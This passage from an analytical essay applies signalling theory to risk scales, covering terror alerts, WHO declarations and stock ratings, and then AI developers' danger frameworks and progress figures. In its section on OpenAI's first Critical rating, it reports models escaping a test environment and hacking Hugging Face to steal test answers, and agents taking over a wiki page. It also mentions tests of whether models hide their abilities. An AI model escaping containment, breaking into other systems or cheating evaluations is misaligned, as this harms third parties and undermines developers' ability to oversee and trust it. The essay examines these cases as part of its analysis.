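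The designers had an administrative reason to want five levels. Each colour indicated protective measures that were mandatory for federal agencies, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shapiro and Cohen found that the original plan was to give agencies and local officials a year to decide what they would do at each level. The White House could then pick the colour that would produce the response it wanted. But the agencies had more urgent work and never wrote these protocols.

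Many people suspected a bias towards alarm. In a survey in August 2004, three months before a presidential election, 38% of likely voters believed that the government might be using the alerts for political reasons. John Kerry, the Democratic candidate, promised to abolish the system. Tom Ridge, who was in charge of the alerts, later wrote that other senior officials had pressed him to raise the level just before the election, though he did not do so.

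The government gave the public little information to settle these doubts. An earlier plan, from January 2001, had described the kind of intelligence that would trigger each alert level, but the presidential directive that set up the colour scale did not. None of the orange alerts up to mid-2007 ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Only one was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and Shapiro and Cohen found no evidence that the alert had led to them.

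Shapiro and Cohen argue that the system failed because its designers assumed people would trust it and gave it no way to regain lost trust. As the alerts lost credibility, the media took them less seriously, which reduced their credibility further. By 2007, in their view, state and local governments and the public had stopped paying attention, an outcome the theory calls babbling.

However, people might have ignored the alerts even if they had trusted the government completely. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), a report by Congress's audit office, drew on questionnaires from 26 federal agencies and 43 states and territories about three orange alerts in 2003 and early 2004. Most of the federal agencies said they operated at high security whatever the alert level, so they had little to add. For those that reported additional costs, the amount was generally less than 1% of their yearly homeland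 security funding. Many agencies and states first heard of the alerts from the media, and they generally received no specific information about the threat.

The May 2003 alert shows how little some alerts conveyed. It listed nuclear power plants, dams, petrol stations, freight trains, bridges, tunnels and banks among the possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. In another survey, 60–80% of state and local organisations wanted to know more about the type, place and time of the threat. The five levels therefore did not cover every response available to them.

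The scale also mixed up two quantities, because each colour was supposed to reflect both how likely an attack was and how serious it would be. The American Psychological Association suggested separating the two, so that an alert could announce, for example, a low probability of a very serious attack. An AI alert scale that combines the likelihood of a disaster with its size would have the same defect, however much people trusted the organisation behind it.

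In 2009 a task force told the government that there was at best indifference to the scale and at worst "a disturbing lack of public confidence". It proposed cutting the levels to three, according to Government Executive's *Task force proposes new three-level alert system* (2009). In April 2011 the government replaced the colours with two levels. GantNews explains that "elevated" meant there was no specific information about when or where an attack would happen, and "imminent" meant the threat was impending or very soon. Each alert had an expiry date, so fear of lowering the level could no longer keep it at yellow for years.

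The department set the requirements for these alerts so high that it had not issued any by December 2015. That month it added a third category, the "bulletin", for general trends and developments that didn't meet those requirements. According to ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015), the first bulletin was to last until June 2016. Officials could again tell people to be watchful for months without announcing a specific threat.

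Suspicion explains well why many people stopped listening to the colour scale, although the lack of specific information probably mattered as much. It doesn't explain why the scale began with five levels. There is moderate evidence that it explains the cut to two. The task force gave lost confidence as its reason for reform, which is the closest officials came in any of the four cases to saying that disbelief required a simpler scale. But the theory implies that removing unused labels changes nothing by itself. If the new system was more credible, the expiry dates and tighter definitions probably contributed more than the smaller number of levels.

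It is also unclear why officials never used two of the colours. Fear of blame for a missed attack gives them a reason never to announce that the risk is low, but the risk may also have been above "guarded" throughout those years. If the officials would never have announced a low risk, they were more like the campaign group that always wants more alarm than like the monitor in the worked case.

### The World Health Organization's yes-or-no declaration

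The International Health Regulations are a legal framework for handling health emergencies that could cross borders, as WHO's *International health regulations* explains. Under the 2005 version, WHO's Director-General, advised by a committee of experts, decided whether or not an outbreak was a "public health emergency of international concern", with no formal level in between.

Critics have suspected the WHO of both kinds of bias. During the swine flu outbreak of 2009, they accused it of alarmism. The WHO kept the names of most of its emergency committee's members secret until the outbreak was over, and in 2010 the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe criticised this secrecy and the possible influence of drug companies. An independent review in 2011 found no evidence of wrongdoing. The WHO declared an emergency over Ebola in August 2014, more than four months after it had learned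 of the outbreak in Guinea, and critics said it had been too anxious to avoid offending the affected countries or harming their economies.

In January 2020 the expert committee disagreed about whether the new coronavirus was an emergency, and the WHO waited another week before declaring one. The committee complained that the yes-or-no choice was too restrictive and asked the WHO to consider an intermediate level. The panel that reviewed the Ebola response had recommended the same in 2015.

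Suspicion is a weak explanation for this two-level scale, because uncertainty about which way a monitor leans tends to allow more levels. The wording of the regulations is a simpler explanation. A declaration allows the Director-General to issue temporary recommendations to governments about travel, trade and other measures, so the regulations had to make clear whether that power applied. The experts who asked for a third level evidently thought that governments would take notice of it.

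The WHO also made finer distinctions outside the formal scale. It raised its assessment of the coronavirus's global risk from "high" to "very high" on 28 February 2020, and on 11 March it called the outbreak a pandemic, although the word had no legal force under the regulations. Many governments introduced their strictest measures in the following weeks. If the word caused them to act, they were treating "pandemic" as a level that the official scale lacked. But infections were also rising fast, so it is impossible to say how much the announcement contributed.

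Member countries agreed in 2024 to amend the WHO's global health rules, and the changes took effect in September 2025. Quick News Africa's *WHO updates global health rules to strengthen pandemic preparedness* (2025) reported that they were meant to better prepare the world for future pandemics. The amendments created a higher level, the "pandemic emergency", for an infectious disease that is spreading widely, overwhelming health systems and seriously disrupting societies, or is at high risk of doing so.

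The critics had wanted an earlier warning below the existing level, but the amendments added a more serious one above it. The top of the scale is the worst place for a new level if governments suspect the WHO of alarmism, and the best if they suspect it of playing dangers down. The new level's definition refers partly to things governments can observe, such as how far a disease has spread, which should make the level more credible in either case.

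The evidence moderately favours the explanation that the designers of the WHO's emergency scale chose it for legal reasons. This evidence is weaker than the evidence on the Fed, because WHO emergencies are rare and governments have many other sources of information about them.

### Stock recommendations before and after the 2002 rules

Brokers traditionally rated shares on a five-level scale: "strong buy", "buy", "hold" and two kinds of "sell". Investors had good reason to suspect that the ratings were too optimistic, because many brokers also earned fees from the companies whose shares they rated, for example by underwriting new issues (arranging their sale to investors). A broker could lose that business by giving a harsh rating, and "sell" ratings were rare.

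Malmendier and Shanthikumar (2007), in *Are small investors naive about incentives?*, used New York Stock Exchange trading records to see who allowed for this. They treated large trades as a sign of professional investors and small trades as a sign of individuals.

| Recommendation | Large traders | Small traders |
|---|---|---|
| Strong buy | Bought | Bought |
| Buy | No reaction | Bought |
| Hold | Sold | No reaction |

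Small traders took the labels literally, while large traders treated each as about one step worse than it sounded. Large traders discounted the labels more when the analyst's firm had underwritten the company's shares. This is the clearest evidence of suspicion in the four cases, because the discount grew with the conflict of interest.

Although the large traders were suspicious, they still reacted differently to each of these three labels, so the scale had at least three meaningful levels for them. The small traders were worse off, like the few receivers in Cai and Wang's experiment who believed their senders.

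In 2002 American regulators introduced rules to reduce these conflicts of interest. Brokers had to publish the percentages of their ratings that amounted to "buy", "hold" and "sell". That December the regulators also announced a settlement with ten large firms, completed in 2003, that required the firms to separate research from investment banking.

Kadan, Madureira and colleagues (2009), in *Conflicts of Interest and Stock Recommendations*, found that many brokers moved from five levels to three after the rules came in. If suspicion had been limiting the number of levels, weaker conflicts should have let brokers use more of them. The most likely reason for the change is that the regulators had asked for figures in three categories, and a three-level scale made it easy to comply. Brokers also kept publishing exact price targets and earnings forecasts, so investors still had finer figures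 that they could later compare with actual results.

Kadan and colleagues found that the rules made optimistic recommendations rarer and more informative, and neutral and pessimistic ones more common and less informative. Analysts whose firms did business with a company were no longer more likely than others to recommend its shares, although they were still reluctant to issue pessimistic ratings. This agrees with Morgan and Stocken's model, in which suspicion of optimism mainly damages the credibility of good news.

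Publishing the percentages may have helped improve the ratings, because it lets investors see how often a broker says "buy", as in Lin and Liu's theory. A broker that inflates many of its ratings has to publish an unusually high percentage of "buys". These percentages are meaningful because brokers rate thousands of stocks. The settlement and the new rules came close together, so it is hard to tell which of them improved the ratings.

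There is therefore strong evidence that suspicion changed how professional investors read the ratings, but only weak evidence that it determined the number of levels. The move to three levels is evidence against the latter, unless brokers and investors had in practice been using fewer than the five labeled levels.

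## Judging the announcements AI developers and evaluators make

In 2026 OpenAI rated the danger of its models on a scale with two named levels, but it reported how well they predict text as a figure with two decimal places. A good explanation of the coarse scale also has to explain why the other measure was so precise. The six tests for telling a forced scale from a chosen one can help explain the difference. Applying these tests to AI is an inference from the theory, and developers have so far made very few announcements that they could be applied to.

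### The scales in use

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) covers three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model rated High significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. A model rated Critical creates a kind of threat with no ready precedent.

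When OpenAI dropped the "low" and "medium" levels in April 2025, its recent models had already reached "medium" for persuasion, according to Axios. The public therefore lost a distinction that OpenAI had been using. OpenAI also stopped evaluating persuasion under the framework at that time. Sandhini Agarwal, a safety researcher at the company, said the framework was meant to focus on catastrophic risks.

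For self-improvement, a model is High if, compared with 2024, it helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant. It is Critical if it is a "superhuman research-scientist agent", or if it produces a new generation of models in a fifth of the time this took in 2024 and keeps doing so for several months. OpenAI's example of a generation is the step from its o1 model to o3, which would take about four weeks at that speed.

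Anthropic's first policy also tied levels of ability to required precautions, which it called AI Safety Levels. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company committed to pausing development if it couldn't put adequate precautions in place before a model reached the next level. Anthropic substantially rewrote the policy on 24 February 2026. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objected that the rewrite broke promises many people had relied on in making important decisions, and that the new version's basic principle was flexibility. In the theory's terms, Anthropic turned out to have less power to commit than some of its audience had assumed. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on 8 July makes periodic Risk Reports central. In August the company compared its progress in automating research with a single threshold,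 a doubling of speed.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, as revised in September 2025, sets "critical capability levels" for particular dangers. For AI research, one level marks a substantial acceleration of progress and another marks full automation.

Outside evaluators tend to describe severity by comparing models with people. METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley that tests AI models, estimates how long people take to do the tasks that a model completes half the time. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, compares models with people at different levels of skill. In its first trends report, in December 2025, it found that models completed apprentice-level hacking tasks about half the time, up from about a tenth in early 2024. The International AI Safety Report 2026 describes each risk and the evidence for it in prose.

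No government appears to issue a general alert level for AI similar to the American colour-coded terrorism alerts. The EU's AI Act sorts uses of AI into risk categories, but these determine the legal duties attached to a product and don't indicate how serious AI progress has become.

### How OpenAI reached its first Critical rating

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a locked-down test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, to steal the answers to a cybersecurity test they were taking. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI treated as High, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 25 July that several outsiders thought the models might already be Critical.

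Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the unreleased model appeared to meet the criteria and asked whether OpenAI disputed this. Tyler Johnson, founder of the watchdog group the Midas Project, said that under a plain reading of the policy, the models were at the highest level. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said that if the break-in didn't count as Critical, OpenAI had to explain how the threshold worked. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating. A spokesperson called the incident unprecedented and promised a technical report once the company finished its review.

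The threshold's wording leaves room for dispute. A model can become Critical by finding and exploiting unknown flaws "of all severity levels" in many well-defended systems. Johnson acknowledged that the threshold might require a more severe flaw than those used against Hugging Face, such as one that gives an attacker deep control of an operating system. Outsiders can't check whether a monitor is keeping to a cutoff if they don't know where it lies.

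The announcements then followed quickly.

- On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached Critical. It had come to this conclusion the night before, after several days of tests.
- On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the rating. It reported that Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, had found and used two unknown flaws during another test, and had taken control of a computer through a well-defended browser.
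- On 3 September, the company released the model as GPT-6 Astra, as OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) records.

OpenAI said that Astra had taken no part in the Hugging Face break-in and was the first model to receive a Critical rating, so OpenAI had evidently not rated the unreleased model from July that high.

"Cannot rule out" worked as an extra level between the official levels, High and Critical. It could mean that the danger was a little below Critical, or that OpenAI didn't yet know how great the danger was. The public learned more from it than they would have from "High". A monitor could use such phrases to fine-tune reactions, but OpenAI's announcement also had consequences for its own work.

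OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports some of those consequences. In the week after the August announcement, the computing power that researchers used for one kind of training on Astra-class models fell by 59.2%. The computing power they used on other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop. These figures imply a fall of only about 2% in the total. The announcement therefore delayed work on one model but left most of the computing power in use. It was not pure cheap talk, but it was probably less of a burden on the company than the restrictions on Astra alone would suggest.

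### What OpenAI published about its own progress

The same report, dated 6 September, gives much finer figures on how far AI was speeding up OpenAI's research. By mid-August, the company's research staff were running AI agents for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day of human work. The median researcher used over $600 of AI a day at list prices, and those at the 90th percentile used over $7,000. Agents were succeeding at more tasks than in January, but on tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, over half of their successes still needed at least one human intervention. OpenAI concluded that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern".

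On 18 November OpenAI published a second report with the main title *Research acceleration* (2026), which estimated that its agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks unaided. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, pointed out that the results were uneven. The agents succeeded at 79% of training-run monitoring tasks but failed at 75% of the difficult coding tasks involved in running finished models. A company that cared only about impressing people would have had little reason to publish the 75% failure rate.

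A measure of the models themselves followed four days later. Developers first train a language model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a large amount of text. Log-perplexity measures how badly the model predicts text it hasn't seen, so lower is better. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 scored about 0.91, and a model at about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking mathematics. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the typical probability that a model gave to the correct next token rose from 40% for GPT-4 to 47% for the later model.

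In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), argued that developers should use this measure to compare models and set shared safety standards. He expected "further transformative capabilities" at a log-perplexity of about 0.68 to 0.70, but did not know what they would be. He proposed that developers agree not to go below some limit until they reached a definite milestone in understanding and monitoring AI.

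*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, fitted a trend to the figures. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast. Going from 0.76 to the middle of Pachocki's range would take about five months at the newer rate and over three years at the older one. A statement that a model was "High" could not have supported a calculation like this.

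### Whether outsiders can check these figures

Outsiders can check very little of this without OpenAI's help.

| Published in 2026 | Figure | What an outsider would need to check it |
|---|---|---|
| 6 September | 3.1 agent workdays for each human workday | Records of how long OpenAI's agents ran |
| 6 September | Over $600 of AI a day for the median researcher | Records of each researcher's use |
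| 18 November | 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks completed unaided | The tasks, their results and OpenAI's method of judging success |
| 22 November | Log-perplexity from about 0.99 to below 0.8 | The models before further training, and text from OpenAI's private code |

OpenAI disclosed some weaknesses in its September figures. It used an AI program to classify agents' successes and left out tasks whose outcome was unclear. It said the figures covered most but not all use of agents, and that the easiest things to count, such as code written, were hard to relate to research progress.

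A correct figure can still mislead. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026), published in *Fortune*, said the company's agents were producing more than three days of research output for each day its human researchers worked. *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (Popular AI, 2026) explained that the figure measures only how long the agents ran. They might spend three days on something a person would finish in an hour. *OpenAI Says It Built an 'Automated Research Intern'* (Gear Live, 2026) complained that OpenAI had set the goal, written the definition, taken the measurements and graded itself.

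Specialists were more welcoming to the perplexity figures. Raschka's *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (2026) called them "great and rare transparency". Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) collected other reactions. Ajeya Cotra of METR was very glad that OpenAI had published the figures and hoped other companies would follow. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, thanked the company for sharing more than Anthropic had. Specialists may have welcomed the figures partly because publishing them put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Pachocki said that it gave competitors a clearer picture of OpenAI's position. A company would have reason to do that only if it had some other purpose in mind.

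Despite the welcome, the philosopher Toby Ord worried that the shape of the curve might be an artefact of the measurements. Mowshowitz doubted this but noted that OpenAI had admitted using only a small amount of test text. The company had also changed its tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the figures may not be adjusted for that.

Comparing companies would be even harder. In *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, Davidmanheim (2026) points out that Anthropic's models use many more tokens per word. This makes each token easier to predict, so Anthropic's models would appear closer to any fixed limit than they are.

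If such limits became binding, a developer would also have a reason to make its figures worse. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme example of a very capable model that never writes the letter Z. Its perplexity would be infinite because it would give zero probability to some tokens in the test text. They expect that people would notice such a crude trick, but that detecting subtler versions might require technical auditors with access to the training data. They still favour the proposal if a reasonable third party enforces it. Abu-Fadel (2026), in *OpenAI chief scientist proposes perplexity as a way to limit AI development*, notes that Pachocki did not name a limit, a milestone or anyone to verify compliance.

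### Anthropic's factor of two

One outside group, METR, did get to check a developer's figures. It sent the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff to work at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), they held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test results, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models for the work.

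METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Its main calculation, from a combined index of test scores, gave 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. When it included other developers' models in the index, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration.

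METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said the redacted information was confidential and could help other developers go faster. Readers can see which kinds of evidence METR could and couldn't discuss, but they can't reproduce its reasoning, so they must rely on METR for the conclusion.

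METR also saw the private version of a report that Anthropic published in August. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two versions. In public, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, but by less than a factor of two. In private, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but that the overall speedup might plausibly have passed two. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

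The difference mattered because Anthropic's early warning threshold was two. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the risk of catastrophe from its July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed that threshold.

Anthropic's public statement was true according to its central estimate, but it left readers with a calmer impression than the private report would have. Readers who heard only "below the cutoff" had to react to an average over every possibility from hardly any acceleration to almost a doubling.

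### Accusations of hype and of playing down

People suspect developers of both kinds of bias. David Sacks accused Anthropic of fear-mongering, which is a charge of hype. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the Californian safety law the company supported exempted smaller firms, and that harming start-ups would make no sense because they were among its most important customers. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, made a similar charge in November 2025, after Anthropic reported that hackers had used Claude to carry out most of an attack campaign. He said that people were using dubious studies to scare the public so that regulation would eliminate open models.

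The critics who questioned OpenAI's ratings in July suspected the opposite. Their dispute with the company had begun in February, when GPT-5.3-Codex became the first OpenAI model to reach High for cybersecurity. Safety experts said that OpenAI had released it without safeguards that the framework required. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if a model could also work independently for long periods, and said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown this ability. Nolan reports that after the Hugging Face break-in, Johnson argued that this defence no longer worked because the models had acted alone for days. According to Kahn, evidence emerged in early September that other OpenAI agents had taken over a page on a German wiki and that the company had not disclosed it.

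In May 2026, the online post *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* criticised the company for evaluating itself in the area where evaluation may matter most. Outside organisations had tested GPT-5.5's biological and cyber abilities and whether it would hide its abilities in tests, but nobody outside OpenAI had evaluated self-improvement. The post also objected that OpenAI's framework does not define "generational improvement" or "several months" and gives no way to compare one release with another. METR's later work partly addresses this kind of complaint for Anthropic, but it did not assess OpenAI.

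In the spring of 2026, self-improvement was the closest of OpenAI's three categories to cheap talk. The company could choose the rating, nobody could check it, and the definition was so loose that very different ratings were defensible.

OpenAI's leaders have also issued warnings. On the same day as the September figures, Pachocki published an essay saying that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to "continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". He hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common and wanted mandatory safety frameworks enforced by outside auditors. Kahn found part of the argument circular, because Pachocki also said the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly was to build defences against AI.

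Critics who suspect OpenAI of playing down risks will find a Critical rating alarming, since such a company would admit to the highest level only when the risk is grave. Those who suspect hype will assume the rating also covers much milder risks, as the alarmist's "high" does in the worked case.

Mixed suspicion could in principle make finer ratings believable, but only to people who are unsure which way a developer leans. Sacks and Johnson each seem fairly confident about which way the company they criticised leans, and nobody has measured how many people in the general public are unsure.

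### Whether the levels widen in a suspicious direction

OpenAI's scale in effect has a third, unnamed level below High. It covers everything from a harmless chatbot to a model just short of helping a novice make a known biological weapon. The scale resembles that of a reassuring monitor with a bias of −0.05, whose lowest level covers more than half of all states.

But the width of a level depends on how much the audience's preferred reaction changes within it. OpenAI's framework requires no special safeguards below High. If nobody else would react differently to models in that range either, the level has almost no width, however many models it contains. A scale built around required safeguards would look like this, and researchers at Oxford have recommended building AI risk tiers that way. People who worried about persuasion, though, may well have wanted to know that a model had gone from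 low to medium.

The other levels are wide too. For self-improvement, the range between High and Critical runs from a useful assistant to research at almost five times the speed of 2024, so a doubling like Anthropic's would fall well inside it. Critical has no upper limit. Because every level is so wide, and nobody has measured the reactions people would want within each, we can't tell from this test whether a bias shaped the scale.

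### Whether people respond to differences within a level

Specialists clearly change their views in response to detailed findings from developers and evaluators. OpenAI's highest cybersecurity rating stayed at High from February to August 2026, while log-perplexity was falling quickly. When OpenAI published the log-perplexity figures in November, Mowshowitz concluded that they should make people more confident that progress was accelerating. He reported in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that METR's finding of a doubling at Anthropic also led many people to expect powerful AI sooner. He added that the finding agreed with what OpenAI and Anthropic had already been saying, so it may have mostly confirmed what people already believed.

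This counts against the idea that suspicion stops anyone from believing more than a few categories. But the evidence is early and comes from a small group of readers who follow AI for a living and can partly judge a figure by how models perform in use. The perplexity figures are only two weeks old. In laboratory experiments, receivers often trusted senders too much, and this excess trust faded only after they had seen many senders' records.

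*Fortune* reacted strongly to the exact figure of 3.1 but misread what it measured, which suggests how a wider audience might respond.

### Whether the fine figures describe the danger

Specialists largely believe the figures, even though they are exact and outsiders can't check them. They should not believe them if suspicion makes everything except broad claims unbelievable. Some of the trust may exist because publishing the figures helps competitors, which a developer would rather avoid. A developer that published false figures would also have to keep hundreds of employees quiet about it.

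But none of the figures measures danger. Mowshowitz observes that perplexity changed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, because OpenAI's progress came mostly from the training that follows the prediction stage. Models became far more capable in those years, so someone who tracked only perplexity would have missed most of the change. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a long-standing critic of AI development, remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which point on the scale.

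A reader can therefore believe that a model scored 0.76 without knowing whether the right reaction is 0.60 or 0.65. Getting from the score to the reaction takes a judgement about danger, which a developer's bias would affect. OpenAI expresses that judgement in two levels, and Anthropic expressed it in August as above or below a line. Developers thus give exact figures for things they can count and broad categories for how much anyone should worry, which fits the theory. An innocent explanation fits just as well, because nobody, biased or not, knows how to measure the danger to two decimal places.

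### Whether more trust has brought more detail

OpenAI's official scale became coarser in April 2025, with no sign that suspicion of the company had just increased. Its published figures became much more detailed between September and November 2026, after the Hugging Face break-in, the wiki incident and months of criticism. If suspicion had been limiting what the company could usefully say, one would expect the figures to have become less detailed.

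This doesn't settle the matter, because too much else changed in those months. OpenAI may have published more to win back trust. It also had better measurements and faster progress to report, and Sam Altman, its chief executive, linked the perplexity figures to developers' promise under the White House Accord to set common standards. The danger scale kept the same two levels throughout. The sequence does show that a developer under suspicion can see some point in being more precise.

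### Whether announcements fall just beside a cutoff

Anthropic's 1.97 is the best candidate. If the estimate had been equally likely to fall anywhere between 1.5 and 2.5, it would have had only a 3% chance of landing no more than 0.03 below the line. A monitor that wanted a calmer reaction would have a reason to arrive at such a number.

It is still weak evidence. Commentators noticed this estimate because it was so close to the threshold, and nobody has collected all the cases in which a developer was far from one. An acceleration that grows steadily has to pass 1.97 on its way to 2. METR's own interval of 1.5 to 2.8 also shows that nobody could measure the speed precisely enough for a difference of 0.03 to mean anything. And METR read the private report, so Anthropic did not hide from METR how close the estimate was to the threshold.

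OpenAI might also have stopped just below a cutoff when it rated the models that broke into Hugging Face, as its critics suspected. The Astra case points the other way, because the company concluded that it could not rule out Critical and announced this within a day, before it had finished testing. Three cases that point in different directions are far too few to reveal a pattern.

### Whether each level leads to its own response

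This test gives the clearest support for a chosen scale. Each of OpenAI's two levels carries its own duty, and the company did restrict its work on Astra in August. A model below High triggers neither. For a company deciding what to do with its own models, more levels would add little.

But even OpenAI has more possible responses than its scale has named levels. "Cannot rule out" led to separate restrictions weeks before the company confirmed the Critical rating. Other listeners have many more possible responses. A hospital deciding how urgently to replace old software, or a legislator deciding how much to spend on cyber defence, could use distinctions that don't affect OpenAI's duties.

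The match also doesn't show whether OpenAI put its cutoffs in the right places, since the biased monitor in the yes-or-no case chose the cutoff that suited it. OpenAI's measurable sign of Critical self-improvement is a fivefold acceleration sustained for several months, while Anthropic used a twofold acceleration as its early warning. *OpenAI's red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed* argues that the fivefold test comes too late. If "several months" means six, researchers would make two and a half years' worth of progress at the 2024 pace before the company had to stop.

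The two thresholds serve somewhat different purposes, so the gap between them doesn't prove that either company is biased. An early warning should come before the point at which development must halt. But if an outsider suspects that OpenAI wants a weaker reaction than the public would want, how high it sets its cutoff is better evidence than how few levels its scale has.

The evidence therefore suggests that OpenAI chose the scale it uses for its own decisions, but it doesn't show whether suspicion would limit a more detailed scale addressed to the public. No major developer appears to have published a fine-grained rating of danger itself, such as 73 out of 100, so nobody knows yet whether people would believe one.

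## Making finer announcements believable

A monitor that wants people to believe a rating of 73 out of 100 has to change the conditions under which it speaks, because a longer scale won't make the rating believable. It can bind itself to a reporting rule, and economists have studied several other methods for monitors that can't. In the worked case, some of these other methods remove nearly all of the loss that the audience still suffers with three levels, while another removes less than 1% of it.

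### Evidence the audience can check

Suppose the monitor can either prove the exact state or stay silent, but cannot lie. Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom each analysed this situation in 1981. As Wu (2022) explains in *A Role for Cheap Talk in Disclosure*, a seller who wants buyers to think well of a product has to reveal everything, because buyers would assume the worst from silence. For the alarmist monitor with a bias of 0.05, the worst is a state of zero, and its incentive to stay silent disappears as follows.

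1. If the audience reacts to silence at 0.50, the monitor stays silent only in states from 0.40 to 0.50. In a state of 0.45, for example, silence gets it the reaction of 0.50 that it wants, while proof would get it only 0.45.
2. The average state behind silence is then 0.45, so the audience lowers its reaction to 0.45. The monitor now stays silent only in states from 0.35 to 0.45.
3. The reaction to silence falls by 0.05 a round until it reaches 0.05, and then halves each round. In the end, silence means that there is nothing to worry about.

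The audience learns the state, and both sides do as well as if the monitor had committed to exact reports. For a reassuring monitor, the argument is reversed, and the audience takes silence to mean that the state is 1.

The argument requires the audience to know that the monitor has evidence. Wu lists a 1985 paper by Ronald Dye among the models in which speakers show good news and hide bad news. In Dye's model, the speaker may have no evidence. Suppose a developer always wants the weakest possible reaction, and there is a 10% chance that it never tested its model. The audience can't assume the worst when it hears nothing, because the developer may have no result to publish. In equilibrium, the developer publishes every result below 0.76 and hides the rest, and the audience reacts to silence as it would to a result of 0.76. If the chance that it ran no test is 50%, the developer hides every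 result above 0.59.

With the 10% chance, the audience's loss would be 0.008 if the developer published everything it had. Hiding the serious results raises it to 0.019. A small bias does far less damage. The monitor with a bias of 0.05 would hide only results between about 0.36 and 0.46, which raises the loss from 0.0083 to 0.0088.

Evidence about AI systems seldom proves the whole state. Wu shows that a speaker can then use evidence to narrow the possibilities and cheap talk to choose among those that remain. In one of his examples, a firm has a finance job and an accounting job. Half of the applicants are unskilled, a quarter are financial analysts and a quarter are accountants, and all of them prefer the finance job. The firm loses twice as much from a wrong hire as it gains from a right one. Skilled applicants have a degree, but the degree doesn't show its subject.

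If applicants can only say which job they want, the firm hires nobody, because too many of them are unskilled. It also hires nobody if they can only show a degree, because it would put half of the skilled applicants in the wrong job. The firm does hire when applicants can do both. Analysts show the degree and ask for finance, while accountants show it and ask for each job half the time. The firm accepts everyone with a degree who asks for accounting and half of those who ask for finance. Both requests are then worth the same to an applicant, so neither analysts nor accountants have a reason to change what they say.

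A similar combination helps in the worked case. Suppose an outside laboratory can establish only whether the state is above or below 0.50. Within each half, the monitor can credibly use two levels, so the scale has four, with cutoffs at 0.15, 0.50 and 0.65. At a state of 0.49, the monitor would like to claim the level that starts at 0.50, but the laboratory's result would contradict it. The audience's loss falls to 0.0077, about half the loss with three unchecked levels. A designer who can verify only one thing about an AI system should therefore consider verifying a cutoff near the middle of the scale and leaving the rest to the monitor's judgement.

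### Penalties for false statements

In *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, the speaker can say anything, but lying hurts it, and the harm grows faster than the size of the lie. The harm might come from a fine after an audit, the work of falsifying records, or a dislike of lying. In the paper's main example, it equals k times the squared distance between the claim and the truth. If k is 0.25, overstating the state by 0.20 hurts the monitor as much as a reaction that is 0.10 away from the one it wants.

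With this penalty and a bias of 0.05, the monitor reveals every state below about 0.80 exactly, but it does so in inflated figures.

| True state | What the monitor claims | How the audience reacts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| 0.30 | 0.48 | 0.30 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| Above 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

The audience isn't fooled, because it knows how much the monitor inflates. The monitor still can't stop inflating, because if it truthfully reported 0.60, the audience would think the state was 0.41. The monitor has no reason to inflate further either, since the extra penalty would outweigh the benefit of a stronger reaction from the audience. Near the top of the scale, the monitor runs out of higher numbers to claim, so it gives the same report for all states above 0.80.

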